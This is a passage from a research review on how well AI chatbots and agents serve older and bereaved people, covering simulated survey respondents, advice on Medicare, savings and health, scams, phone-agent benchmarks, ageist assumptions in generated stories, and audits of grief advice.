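On offensiveness, correction cut the error from about 28 points to about 5. Almost all of that improvement came from having any human ratings. Choosing whom to ask made little further difference for the over-50s, and it made the estimates for both younger groups less accurate. The average error rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points for people aged 18 to 34 and from 3.6 to 5.6 for those aged 35 to 49. On politeness, the best corrected estimate was hardly better than the uncorrected model's.

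The over-50s' results rest on very few ratings, about 12 for politeness and 26 for offensiveness. The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, averaging those ratings without the model. By a rough calculation that treats each rating as a yes or a no, that average would be off by about 10 points on politeness and 6 on offensiveness. The full method's error was similar, so its accuracy for a group this small probably came mostly from the human ratings.

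Telling the model the rater's traits was the least reliable approach across the eight models that Mehrotra and colleagues tested. On offensiveness, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average error across all groups of 29 points with a plain prompt and 48 when told the traits. A few examples of human ratings reduced the error to 5 points.

The correction can only move a model towards the people who gave the ratings. Here the raters were people over 50 who take part in paid studies on Prolific, so offline people were still missing.

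### When simulated answers are good enough

Simulation is easiest to defend when a person checks the result before anyone relies on it. A charity planning a survey of widows could try its draft on simulated widows to find confusing questions, then test the revised version on a few real ones. Even this use needs evidence, and *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes a preregistered test of it.

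Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated debates to collect arguments. Readers can judge an argument on its merits, regardless of who or what produced it. The risk is that the debates will miss important arguments. For example, simulated older people might give ten reasons for and against closing a bank branch but never mention that some customers can't read the screen on the cash machine.

A model's estimates of a group's answers can also be useful as a first guess on a well-studied subject such as loneliness. Before anyone acts on those estimates, researchers need to correct them with answers from the group itself, using enough answers to show how large the remaining error could be.

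It is much harder to defend publishing simulated answers as older people's views, or using them to decide which services to cut. None of these studies reports results for widowed people separately or tests a model against offline people alone, so they provide no evidence that simulation works for either group.

Simulated older raters could also distort a chatbot's training. If they resembled Mistral's lonely pensioners, they might prefer answers that offered company and sympathy, even when the user only wanted to know how to renew her bus pass. The chatbot would then learn to give such answers, and the company would record them as approved by older raters.

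## Do older people get worse advice?

Chatbots give some wrong advice on benefits, money and health, and AI systems often misunderstand requests that older people phrase in their own words. It is harder to tell whether older people get worse advice than younger people, because most tests use questions that researchers wrote or include only one age group.

Suppose an 81-year-old American types "card wouldn't go through at the pharmacy again, what now". A chatbot could get the facts wrong by quoting last year's limit on drug costs under Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65. It could misread the question and explain how to replace a bank card. Or it could assume she can't manage the problem herself and suggest she ask her son to deal with it.

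These failures may have different causes. A model can learn Medicare's rules from official pages, so missing text by older people is a more plausible cause of misread questions than of errors about those rules. A model trained on few requests from older people may be worse at interpreting them. Assumptions about older people could come from what others have written about them. In *Breaking Bias*, a review of research on ageism in AI, Amundsen (2025) cautions that under-representation raises the risk of poor results for older people but does not automatically cause them.

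### Money and benefits

In September 2025 Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked six AI tools 40 questions on subjects such as money, health and consumer rights. Its experts rated the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, and combined the ratings into a score out of 100. Perplexity scored highest with 71, ChatGPT got 64 and Meta AI scored lowest with 55, according to Ashfords' *AI tools giving risky consumer advice, warns Which?* (2025). Because the scores cover more than accuracy, ChatGPT's 64 does not mean that 36% of its answers were wrong.

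One question deliberately misstated the annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, as £25,000 instead of £20,000 and asked how to invest it. ChatGPT and Copilot accepted the false figure, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?*. The limit had been £20,000 since 2017, so an outdated web page is an unlikely cause of the error, as is a shortage of older writers.

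A changing rule better explains another error. UKTN (2025) reports that some tools gave wrong figures for broadband compensation, which rises every April. ISA rules are due to change too. The British government announced in November 2025 that from April 2027 people under 65 could put only £12,000 a year into cash ISAs, while older savers could still put in £20,000. A chatbot that gave a 70-year-old the £12,000 limit would be wrong even if its developers had collected plenty of text by people that age.

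Medicare rules also change from year to year. The yearly cap on what patients pay for prescription drugs rose from $2,000 in 2025 to $2,100 in 2026. Even the right figure can mislead patients, because the cap applies only to drugs that their plan covers. In iTiger's *It's crunch time for Medicare open enrollment*, a writer choosing a plan faced an estimated yearly cost of as much as $5,585.40 for drugs and premiums for this reason. The writer had six plans to compare, but the official website compared three at a time in a table of more than 34 rows, so the writer tried ChatGPT.

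Another journalist tried seven chatbots on Medicare, long-term care insurance and Social Security (the American state pension). iTiger's *Should you trust AI for Medicare, Social Security or long-term-care advice?* concludes that they will probably explain the basics well but won't have enough information about the person asking to give reliable personal advice. The missing details, such as prescriptions, doctors and income, are specific to each user, and users can supply them if they know that they matter.

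People who don't use a chatbot may not get accurate advice either. Dugan, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Medicare Information Provided by State Health Insurance Assistance Programs*, tested the free counsellors who help Americans with Medicare. Mystery shoppers tried 306 times to get advice at 131 sites. About 40% of the attempts failed, often because nobody returned the call.

In the 184 sessions that took place, counsellors' accuracy depended heavily on the question. They were right 94.3% of the time about how traditional Medicare differs from Medicare Advantage, its private alternative, but only 26.1% of the time about whether a particular clinician was in a plan's network.

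If failed attempts are included, about 57% of attempts would lead to an accurate answer on the easier question and 16% on the harder one. A chatbot answers immediately, so it could help more people than a counsellor even if it made more mistakes. But its mistakes could be worse, because a caller who hears "I don't know" from a counsellor can still ask someone else.

Langston, Charness and Boot (2023), in *CHATGPT, WHAT IS A DEDUCTIBLE?*, instead compared Google's voice assistant with a large representative sample of Medicare members, and the assistant did significantly worse. It is much older technology than current chatbots, but the comparison is useful because people are better off without advice that is less accurate than what they already believe.

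### Health, medicines and emergencies

Error rates in health tests depend heavily on the questions. In a February 2025 audit, Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots ten questions on each of five topics (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance). Two experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026). By contrast, a Penn State-led study found that models answered everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy.

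The audit deliberately covered subjects on which misinformation is common and used questions likely to produce errors. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* notes that the audit may have overstated the problem, because real users don't always ask such questions. Neither result is specific to older people, who may be more likely to ask about falls or combining medicines than about athletic performance.

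A trial by the Oxford Internet Institute was closer to real use. More than 1,200 British adults each received a detailed medical scenario and talked to a chatbot to decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating the problem at home, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were from 2024.

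When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario directly, the models identified a relevant condition 95% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 35% of the time. The models alone chose the right next step 56% of the time, compared with less than 44% for people using them. People who used a search engine or another source of their choice did at least as well as those who used a chatbot.

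Missing medical knowledge can't explain the drop from 95% to 35%. Some users left out important symptoms, and some models gave good and bad suggestions together. According to Crooks and Liars (2026), OpenAI replied that it had since phased out the version in the trial and that its newer models were significantly better. Those models may well narrow the gap, especially if they ask about symptoms users haven't mentioned.

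The trial's headline results combine adults of all ages. Emergencies may be harder to recognise in older people, since an infection in someone of 85 may show up as sudden confusion without a fever. AARP's *More People Are Turning to AI for Health Advice* (2026) reports that experts warn chatbots can miss emergencies. Medical textbooks document these unusual symptoms well, so a model can learn them, but it also needs to be given the patient's age.

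The American Geriatrics Society publishes a list of drugs that older people should usually avoid. The list includes diphenhydramine, an ingredient in many over-the-counter sleeping pills in the US, because it can cause confusion. A chatbot that recommends these pills to everyone who can't sleep would give worse advice to an 80-year-old than to a younger adult.

Missing data could limit the medical facts a model can learn. Drug trials have often left out very old people and people with several illnesses. If nobody has measured how a drug affects these patients, no model can learn it from published research. More forum posts by older people would do little to fill this gap, which would require trials that include these patients.

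### Scams

Medicare's advice is a standard for judging what a chatbot tells someone about a suspicious call. *Medicare Warns Seniors to Watch for Fraud During Open Enrollment* (2026) tells people to hang up on unwanted calls, ignore uninvited emails and texts, and never give their Medicare number, Social Security number or financial details to anyone they don't know. Agents who sell Medicare plans need permission before contacting someone.

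Suppose a man asks what papers he should have ready for "the Medicare fellow who's ringing back at three". A checklist with his Medicare number at the top would answer his question but help the scammer. A better reply would be that the call is probably a fraud. A model could have learned every rule on Medicare's list and still give him the checklist if it treated the caller as genuine.

### How older people phrase requests

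*How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how language use changes with age. In one experiment, older adults telling a story from pictures more often used pronouns such as "he" or "it" with unclear meaning. Older people also more often struggle to recall a word they know. With early spoken systems, some older users chatted as they would with a person, while others gave short commands.

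In *Helping the Helper*, Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real questions about phones and tablets from 27 people aged 60 to 87. Some questions came directly from these people, and others came through friends or relatives who help them with technology. The questions ranged from 5 to 223 words. The most common problem, found in 24 questions, was missing context, such as which device or app the person was using. Thirteen were too vague, twelve included irrelevant details, and nine were long-winded. A few people used their own terms, such as "tongue" for voice commands.

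The researchers then had GPT-4o read a question and ask up to three follow-up questions, as a good human helper might. They answered from the original conversation, or with "I do not know" if it didn't contain the answer. GPT-4o then rewrote the question for a web search and proposed a single solution.

For 48 questions, a Google search with the original wording found a correct solution 35% of the time, compared with 69% when GPT-4o rewrote the question. GPT-4o's own solutions were also correct 69% of the time, and wrong 17% of the time. Rewriting the questions with OS-Atlas, a smaller model, did not improve search results.

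The 35% figure is for Google search without AI-generated answers, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o would answer an older person's original question. Clearer wording accounts for only part of the improvement, because the rewritten questions also included new information from the follow-up answers.

Younger people had trouble with the original questions too. Forty-eight adults with a median age of 28 said they understood 66% of the originals and 94% of the rewritten versions, though the researchers had included only correct rewrites. If younger people also struggle to understand the questions, better training data alone will not solve the problem, because a question may leave out a necessary detail, such as which phone the person has. Younger users may leave out such details as well, but the study collected no questions from them.

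Thirty-four people aged 63 to 91 (median 72) judged GPT-4o's follow-up questions and solutions favourably. They said they could answer the follow-up questions in 80% of ratings and "maybe" in another 10%. They said they could follow the solutions' instructions in 82% of ratings and "maybe" in another 13%. Their median rating was 5 out of 5 for confidence in following the solutions and 4 for ease.

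These raters saw only solutions that experts had already judged correct, and they did not try them on a device. They were also fairly skilled with mobile devices, and those with more skill felt more confident. The results show that many older people who are online find clear instructions from a model manageable, but the results are weaker evidence about beginners dealing with a frozen screen.

Other research also suggests that well-timed help is useful. Knoeferle and colleagues describe an experiment with a smart-home assistant in which early hints about a specific task helped older users adapt to what the system could do. The timing of the hints made no difference to how younger users spoke to the assistant. Sharifi and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people with little technical expertise prefer a system that guides them through a task to one that does everything for them.

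### Requests to phone agents

AI agents that carry out tasks themselves are now common. A phone agent, for example, looks at the screen, then taps, swipes and types. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine phone agents on 249 requests from 28 Chinese people aged 59 to 84. The researchers interviewed them about what they did on their phones and what they wanted an agent to do. Many of the requests concerned shopping, payments, transport, messages and phone settings.

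Most of the requests (78%) were under 20 characters long. The researchers sorted them into five types. About 38% left out necessary details and 19% were indirect, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." Another 13% referred to something on the screen as "this" or "that", and 12% contained hesitations or corrections. The remaining 18% were clear and explicit.

Agents carried out 130 of the tasks in live apps. For the other 119, which included payments and ride bookings, the researchers compared each agent's actions with recordings of people doing the same task.

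| System | All 249 tasks | Live apps | Recorded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 70% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 47% | 76% | 16% |
| GUI-Owl 1.5 | 45% | 68% | 20% |
| UI-Venus 1.5 | 41% | 51% | 31% |
| AutoGLM | 37% | 52% | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 23% | 40% | 4% |

No system completed more than half of the tasks overall. The recorded tasks probably understate how well the agents would do in practice, because an agent failed if it took a route that nobody had recorded, whereas in live apps it could recover from a wrong turn. The recorded tasks also came from different apps, so they may have been harder.

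To test how much wording mattered, Zhan and colleagues rewrote 100 requests as short, direct instructions and ran them on two systems. AutoGLM completed 61 of the rewritten requests, up from 37 of the originals, and Qwen3-VL-Flash completed 46, up from 23. The breakdown by type of request makes these large gains harder to interpret.

| Type of request | AutoGLM, original | AutoGLM, rewritten | Qwen3-VL-Flash, original | Qwen3-VL-Flash, rewritten |
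|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and explicit (18) | 5 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| All other types (82) | 32 | 52 | 20 | 39 |

Rewriting raised success almost as much on the clear requests (22 percentage points for both systems) as on the unclear ones (23 or 24 points). Before rewriting, the agents had done slightly worse on the clear requests. This suggests that unclear wording was not the main difficulty, though with only 18 clear requests, chance could hide a real difference. Rewriting may have helped mainly by putting requests into the form these agents handle best, which few people of any age would use.

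Zhan and colleagues also examined AutoGLM's 63 failures in live apps. In 36, it misunderstood the request or kept looking for a function that wasn't available, and in 21 it lost track of a task with several steps. The other six came from problems such as tapping in the wrong place or assuming an app was installed. The agents received one request and could not discuss it, which ruled out the follow-up questions that GPT-4o had used in the technology-support study.

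ElderBench shows that these agents often fail on older people's requests. It doesn't include younger people's requests for the same tasks, so it can't show that the agents fail older people more often. A 25-year-old might also say "it's too quiet" and expect the phone to get louder.

Missing data could explain some of these failures, since older people send a small share of the messages that companies can learn from. Training a model on more of their requests and checking whether it makes fewer mistakes would test this directly. Sharifi and colleagues published 514 questions that could be used for this training. GPT-4o wrote them in the style of older people's real questions, and two experts who reviewed 50 of them thought nine were unlikely to have come from an older person.

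### What models assume about older people

A chatbot can have the right facts, understand the request and still treat an older person as less capable than she is. Psychologists call kind but patronising treatment benevolent ageism. Examples include taking over a task she could do herself and praising her warmly for sending an email.

In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) looked for such assumptions in stories. They had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 write 594 stories of about 500 words on 22 everyday subjects, including online banking, career growth and making friends. A third of the prompts asked for a story about an older adult, a third about a younger adult, and a third about "a person".

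When the prompt asked for a story about "a person" and gave no age, the median age of the main character was 30, compared with 23 in the stories about younger adults and 72 in those about older adults. Of the 198 characters in the stories about "a person", only 6% were between 40 and 59, and 15 were 60 or over, all 15 in Gemini's stories. Most stories did not state an age, so another model, Claude Opus 5.5, estimated it from clues such as work and family.

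If a chatbot also treats a user of unknown age as someone of about 30, it could give an 80-year-old the wrong advice about sleeping pills. The study did not test this, and the age a model gives a character in a story may differ from the age it assumes for a real person. This is easy to check by asking the same health question with and without an age.

In about 55% of the stories about older adults, younger characters gave the main character substantial help, while people of the same age did so in 8%. Some helpers took decisions away from the older person. In one story a daughter renovated her father's home for his safety, and in another an automated refrigerator locked a drawer to protect its owner. Older characters solved the main problem themselves in 46% of stories, compared with 57% for younger ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

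Older characters' social lives often centred on people they had lost, while younger characters were making new friends. Technology mostly helped older characters cope with difficulties and helped younger ones try new things. The stories were seldom hostile. They often celebrated an older person for learning or succeeding, but treated this as surprising. Gemini named 64 of its 66 older main characters Arthur.

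The study did not compare these stories with stories by human writers, who may make similar choices. Sojib and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues that did compare models with people. The models expressed less hostile ageism than people did, and about as much benevolent ageism.

In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) tested how giving a model the reader's age affects the messages it writes. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 wrote short messages promoting either clean energy or fossil fuels to men and women in four age groups. Islam counted words linked to traits such as warmth, competence and frailty, and compared the age groups using an odds ratio. For warmth, this is the odds that a trait word in one group's messages is a warmth word, divided by the same odds for all the other groups.

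The odds ratio for warmth in messages to people over 65 was 6.3 for GPT-4o and Llama and 3.4 for Mistral, where 1 would mean no difference. These figures come from only 16 messages per model, four of them for people over 65.

A made-up example shows how sensitive such a ratio can be. Suppose two of the ten trait words in the messages to older people express warmth, and one of the 30 in all other messages does. Islam's method adds one to each count to avoid dividing by zero, which gives

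(3 / 9) / (2 / 30) = 5

If the messages to older people contained one warmth word instead of two, with the same total, the ratio would be (2 / 10) / (2 / 30) = 3.

In a larger test, the models wrote 1,320 messages that also mentioned a theme and an American region. Islam concludes that messages to older people tended to have a warmer, softer tone, while the effect of age on how forcefully they urged the reader to act varied between models. One message told older men that clean energy would save them money for fishing trips. The prompts had asked for messages suited to an age group, so some difference was to be expected. Older readers might like the warmer tone, but Islam did not ask any.

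This kind of assumption could affect advice even if every sentence in the advice is true. A chatbot asked how to meet people after moving to a new town might suggest a lunch club to a 75-year-old and an evening class to a 35-year-old. Some models also overstate older people's loneliness, which could influence such suggestions. Stories and energy messages are only indirect evidence that chatbots do this in ordinary conversations.

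Missing data is a reasonable explanation for these assumptions, because other people often describe older people unflatteringly. Sojib and colleagues cite an analysis of two centuries of American English in which portrayals of older people became more negative over time. More text by older people might offset some of this negativity, or it might change little, since older people can hold the same stereotypes about their own age group.

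### Who takes part in the tests

Older people rarely take part in the studies that might reveal such problems. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI tools for tracking or managing emotions. In 33, the participants were between 18 and 40. One study was of teenagers, and ten did not report ages. The remaining study tested a talking robot with two people whose average age was 85.

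The studies that set out to include older people also miss some of them. Sharifi and colleagues accepted only people who used a mobile device at least once a week for their diary study, and none of their participants was new to the technology. That rule is sensible for a study of problems with phones, but it excludes people who have given up on their phones because nobody could explain how to use them.

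Older people may supply a test's questions without judging the answers. In ElderBench's live tests, Qwen3-VL-Flash, one of the nine systems being tested, decided from screenshots whether a task had succeeded. Its verdicts matched human checks of AutoGLM's results 93% of the time. But the people who made the requests did not judge the results, so the test can't show whether the woman who couldn't hear her phone would have found it loud enough.

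## How do models answer people after a bereavement or another life event?

Groups defined by life events raise a problem because people keep entering and leaving them, whereas someone over 65 stays in that age group. A man whose wife died three weeks ago will probably have different questions in six months, and in five years he may be married again.

Even a rater pool with the right share of widowed people would include very few who are newly bereaved. Suppose that 60 of a company's 1,000 raters are widowed and that widowhood lasts 12 years on average. About five of them would have lost their partner in the past year, and about one in the past three months.

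Few AI data sets record life events, but household surveys are better at this. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026), a paper on giving simulated people life histories, uses a survey question with nine answers for legal marital status, including separate ones for widowed people and surviving civil partners. Another question covers whether the person lives with someone as a couple, so researchers can tell which widowed people have a new partner at home. Neither question records when the death happened.

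People in the worst of their grief are also unlikely to take rating work. Someone who has a funeral to arrange and can't sleep has little reason to join a platform and compare chatbot answers. Older people may be especially hard to reach. Payne and Lunardini (2024) write in *Grief Coach, a Text-Based Grief Support Intervention* that older people experience more bereavement but are less likely to seek support. Both authors work for a company that provides such support by text message. A developer could instead ask people who were widowed years ago, but they may not remember what they wanted to hear in the first month.

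### What models recommend for ordinary grief

The broadest evidence on grief advice comes from *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026), which audited the mental health advice of 41 models from eight developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. The team wrote 19 short cases, each in three versions, in which a clinician describes a patient, a carer describes a relative, or a person describes themselves.

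Each case came with either an open question about what the model would recommend or a yes-or-no question about medication, therapy, medical procedures or apps. Every model answered every combination three times, for a total of 35,055 answers. In a second test, 29 of the models rated long lists of treatments for each case, from −3 (harmful) to +3 (excellent).

In one case, a person whose husband or wife died about three weeks ago cries, sleeps badly and eats little but still manages from day to day. The researchers included this case of ordinary grief and one about mild stress in a new job as controls, because recommending no formal treatment is a reasonable answer to either.

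| | Ordinary grief | Mild stress | All 19 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions named per answer to the open question | 5.0 | 1.6 | 11.8 |
| Answers that advised seeing a professional | 79% | 64% | 85% |
| Answers that said the model was not a doctor or not qualified | 7% | 8% | 11% |

The count of five interventions includes helplines, charities and books, and anything a model mentioned without advising against it, so it does not mean five treatments for someone who may need none.

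Supportive psychotherapy, in which a therapist mainly listens and encourages, appeared in 54% of answers to the open question and the therapy question combined. The models rated both supportive psychotherapy and no therapy as suitable, with average ratings of +2.8 and +1.8. Their answers were more cautious about complicated grief therapy, a treatment for grief that does not ease. Of the 246 answers that mentioned it, 211 described it as a treatment for persistent grief or as something the person did not need now.

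The wording of the question greatly affected what the answers mentioned. Complicated grief therapy came up in 6% of answers to the open question but, by implication, in nearly half of answers to the question about therapy. The meditation app Calm came up in 1% of answers to the open question and 84% of answers to the question about apps.

The answers also depended on who was asking. Across all 19 cases, models advised carers and patients to see a professional in 95% of answers, compared with 66% for clinicians. Models also sometimes gave patients less information. For binge-eating disorder, they mentioned the only drug that American regulators have approved for it, without being asked about it, in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to carers and 18% to patients. The published figures for grief combine all three groups, so it is unclear whether models tell bereaved people less than they tell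 clinicians.

All three versions of the grief case also describe the grief as looking normal, so the audit doesn't show whether models could recognise ordinary grief without being told, or notice when it had become something worse. It recorded which interventions models named, but not how kindly they worded their answers. The researchers sent single questions straight to the models, whereas consumer chatbots add their own instructions and may remember earlier conversations.

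### When grief needs treatment

The models' advice mostly fits clinical guidance. The two main diagnostic manuals now include prolonged grief disorder, according to *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026). *The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 10% of bereaved people develop the disorder. For a diagnosis, the World Health Organization's manual requires at least six months of severe, persistent grief, and the American manual requires twelve for adults. Nobody could be diagnosed after three weeks, so the models were right to reserve specialist therapy for later.

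*Family Bereavement Support Interventions in Specialist Adult Palliative Care* sets out the three levels of support that guidance usually describes for everyone else. The first is general information, such as leaflets. The second is support from community groups, trained volunteers or clergy, and the third is specialist mental health care. Suggesting psychotherapy in more than half of answers about ordinary grief goes somewhat beyond the first level, but it is defensible because *A rapid review of the evidence for online interventions for bereavement support* estimates that around 40% of people would benefit from more help than family and friends can give.

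It is less certain that the extra help works. In the palliative care review, three studies found a significant effect on grief and six did not, but the review of online support found that it reduced grief and depression. With results this mixed, a model has little basis for pressing therapy on someone who seems to be coping.

Grief also has a practical side. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* describes the dual-process model, a widely used theory that healthy grieving involves moving back and forth between the loss itself and the work of rebuilding a life. A widow who asks how to take over the gas bill may be doing some of that rebuilding. If a chatbot answers with two paragraphs of condolence and a helpline number, the response is kind but not very useful to her.

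### Comfort that misses the mark

A reply can recommend the right thing and still hurt. Almajed and ALdayel (2025), in *Incongruent Positivity*, studied cheerful replies that dismiss a problem, understate it or promise an unrealistic recovery. They paired each of 379 posts from Reddit forums on grief and stress with two replies, the highest-ranked one from a person and one from Llama 3.2 1B. Two trained annotators labelled every reply.

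They judged 15.4% of the model's replies dismissive, compared with 7.0% of people's, and 33.0% minimising, compared with 26.8%. The model appears to have done worse on both measures.

These numbers may be unreliable. The annotators found nothing wrong with 76.1% of people's replies and judged 26.8% minimising, which adds up to more than 100% even though no reply should have both labels. The model's shares add up to only 69%, even though every reply should have at least one label. The annotators also agreed poorly on these posts, scoring 0.31 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.88 on posts seeking everyday advice.

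The model, Llama 3.2 1B, is also a poor proxy for current chatbots because it is small enough to run on a phone. The researchers compared its single attempt with the reply that Reddit users had liked best, and the results mix grief with stress about things like exams. They show that misplaced cheerfulness occurs and is hard to judge, but not how often a bereaved person would encounter it today.

Larger and newer models also tend to offer solutions too soon. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 49 models on emotional conversations in seven areas, including grief. GPT-5.5 played the person seeking support, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each model from 1 to 10 on several traits. The leading models scored lowest on holding back advice when they should.

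The newer GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on this trait than GPT-4.1, although its average over all traits barely fell. GPT-5 could evidently listen without trying to solve the problem, but did not do so by default. When the researchers told it to respond that way, its score rose by 3.46 points and passed GPT-4.1's usual score.

Models gave these scores, and mourners might give different ones. When Huang and colleagues tried the method on real support conversations, its scores correlated only weakly with people's own ratings, at about 0.40 on one measure and 0.15 on another. Some bereaved people may also want a list of things to do.

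### What mourners said about early chatbots

In a 2023 study, Xygkou and colleagues interviewed ten people who had used chatbots while grieving. Most used Replika, an app that acts as a friend or partner, or Project December, which can imitate a particular person. One had built his own bot from his conversations with his father. Replika and Project December predate ChatGPT, so the interviews are now mainly of historical interest.

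Several people valued having something to talk to late at night, when nobody else was available. Others used a bot that imitated the dead person so they could say goodbye or have a conversation they had missed. They knew it was a simulation, and some still found it helpful. A widower who used Replika as a romantic partner described it as a kind of replacement for his wife.

Some users also had problems with the bots. One man complained that his Replika forgot the subject after two sentences, and another became frustrated when his chatbot's replies turned strange after he had come to rely on it. Xygkou and colleagues warn that a fault like this could cause a crisis for someone who depends on a chatbot in the first months of grief.

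The researchers recruited participants through social media and chatbot forums, which probably favoured people who liked the technology. Nine of the ten participants were men, although most widowed people are women. Only two of the ten had lost a wife or fiancée.

Later research has often focused on bots that imitate the dead. *Remember You* (2026) draws on interviews with people who use them, and *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* draws on interviews with members of the public in Guangdong, China, in October 2024. An older widow is more likely to ask an ordinary chatbot how to close her husband's bank account than to use one of these bots, but neither set of interviews covers that kind of question.

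### Faith, loyalty and moving on

Some questions after a death have no correct answer for a model to learn. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) reports that users of the chatbot site Character.AI disagreed about whether to recreate a dead partner or pet. They were partly arguing about what the living owe the dead, which more facts would not settle. One user compared the practice to the old custom of talking at a grave. Another warned a bereaved man that the bot might displace his memory of his girlfriend, so that "you could lose her twice", and some rejected the idea outright.

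The same is true of some practical questions. People often advise the newly widowed to wait a year before selling the house. That is generally sensible, but it doesn't help a widow who can't pay the mortgage, and another widow may want to stay for good because her husband built the house. A chatbot that calls the house "too big for one person" is already favoring a sale.

A widower who asks whether eight months is too soon to start dating will probably hear from a model that there is no right time. This neutral-sounding answer assumes that the decision is his alone. Some families would disagree, and some religions have rules about remarriage. Islamic law, for example, requires a widow to wait four months and ten days.

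Faith also affects what comforts people. One man in the 2023 interviews was moved when the simulation of his father offered to pray for him, as his real father would have. Another mourner might have found this unbearable. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) found in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* that Reddit users take spiritual questions to chatbots, and that one risk is that chatbots displace religious authorities. Their study is not about bereavement. None of the grief studies compares religious and secular replies or tests advice on houses and new partners.

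There is some evidence on how a model describes widowed people. Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Purdah and Patriarchy*, had mT0-xxl, an open model from 2022, write stories, to-do lists and descriptions of hobbies in ten South Asian languages. The people in them varied by religion, sex, marital status and number of children. The researchers translated the results into English and looked for 923 words that they had linked to social expectations in the region. Each word's score for a group was

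(the word's share of the group's text) × [log((N + 1) / (d + 1)) + 1]

where N is the number of combinations of group and task, and d is how many of them contain the word. A word scores highly if it is common in one group's text and rare elsewhere.

In the stories, the words most typical of widowed and divorced women included "lose" and "home", while those most typical of married Hindu men included "love" and "happy". In the descriptions of hobbies and values, widowed and divorced women were linked to "household" more than to "family". Asking the model to remove bias from its text made little difference.

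Some of this is expected, since a story about a widow will usually mention that she lost someone, and word counts can't distinguish that from a stereotype. But a to-do list or a hobby has no obvious connection with widowhood, so a model that keeps mentioning housework in those answers is adding something the prompt didn't call for.

### Pregnancy loss, divorce, terminal illness and caring

In *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) directly compared models with professionals on pregnancy loss and divorce. They collected 625 real requests for help in Bangladesh. Licensed psychologists answered 188 of them in Bangla, and three models answered the rest. Another model, Grok 4, scored the answers from 1 to 5, and psychologists checked its decisions.

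| Reply | Emotional sensitivity | Cultural fit | Clarity | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscarriage, psychologists | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Miscarriage, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Miscarriage, GPT-4o mini | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Divorce, psychologists | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Divorce, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Divorce, GPT-4o mini | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

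The third model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, matched Gemini on miscarriage and fell between the other two on divorce. All three were furthest behind the psychologists on cultural fit, the measure where values matter most, and came closest to them on clarity.

The psychologists and the models answered different requests, which could explain some of the gap. The researchers also showed the models examples of the psychologists' answers and told them to consider Bangladeshi culture. An ordinary user would not do this and might get a worse reply. None of the raters was chosen for having been through a miscarriage or a divorce.

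The evidence on terminal illness concerns bias. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) tested models from early 2025 or earlier with questions designed to draw out prejudice about patients, and graders found bias in 33% of the answers. Because of how the questions were designed, this figure is not an estimate of how often a dying person or a relative would get a biased answer to an ordinary question.

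Carers themselves have rated at least one chatbot. In *GPT-Powered Chatbot-Based Positive Psychology Intervention for Well-Being Among Parents of Children*, 19 parents of autistic children used a GPT-based chatbot and rated it an average of 5.7 out of 7 for satisfaction and 5.3 for empathy. Their well-being rose by 13 points on a 100-point scale, but the study had no control group, so it might have risen without the chatbot.

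The parents' ratings can't show how a man caring for a wife with dementia would rate the models' answers. He may ask about her wandering at night, or when to stop caring for her at home and find a nursing home. The 2026 audit includes carers, but none of its 19 cases involves dementia. None of these studies covers prisoners or people newly released from prison, so they provide no evidence on how well models advise either group.

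### Too little text, or the wrong judges?

Bereaved people write a great deal on forums, so models may have plenty of text on grief, and the gap may lie in who judges the answers. Some results fit this explanation. Most answers that mentioned complicated grief therapy attached the right condition to it, so the models had the medical knowledge. GPT-5 held back its advice when told to, which suggests that it had learned how to listen but its training had favoured solving problems.

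The people who receive such answers seldom judge them. Flathers and colleagues had a model classify the advice and their own team members check it. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two annotators from a university counselling programme checked models' ratings of emotional support. Almajed and ALdayel did not report their annotators' backgrounds, so readers cannot tell whether any were bereaved.

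No published study appears to have asked a group of widowed people to judge chatbots' everyday advice. The PRISM data set comes closest, but its 21 widowed participants are too few to show what widowed people prefer.

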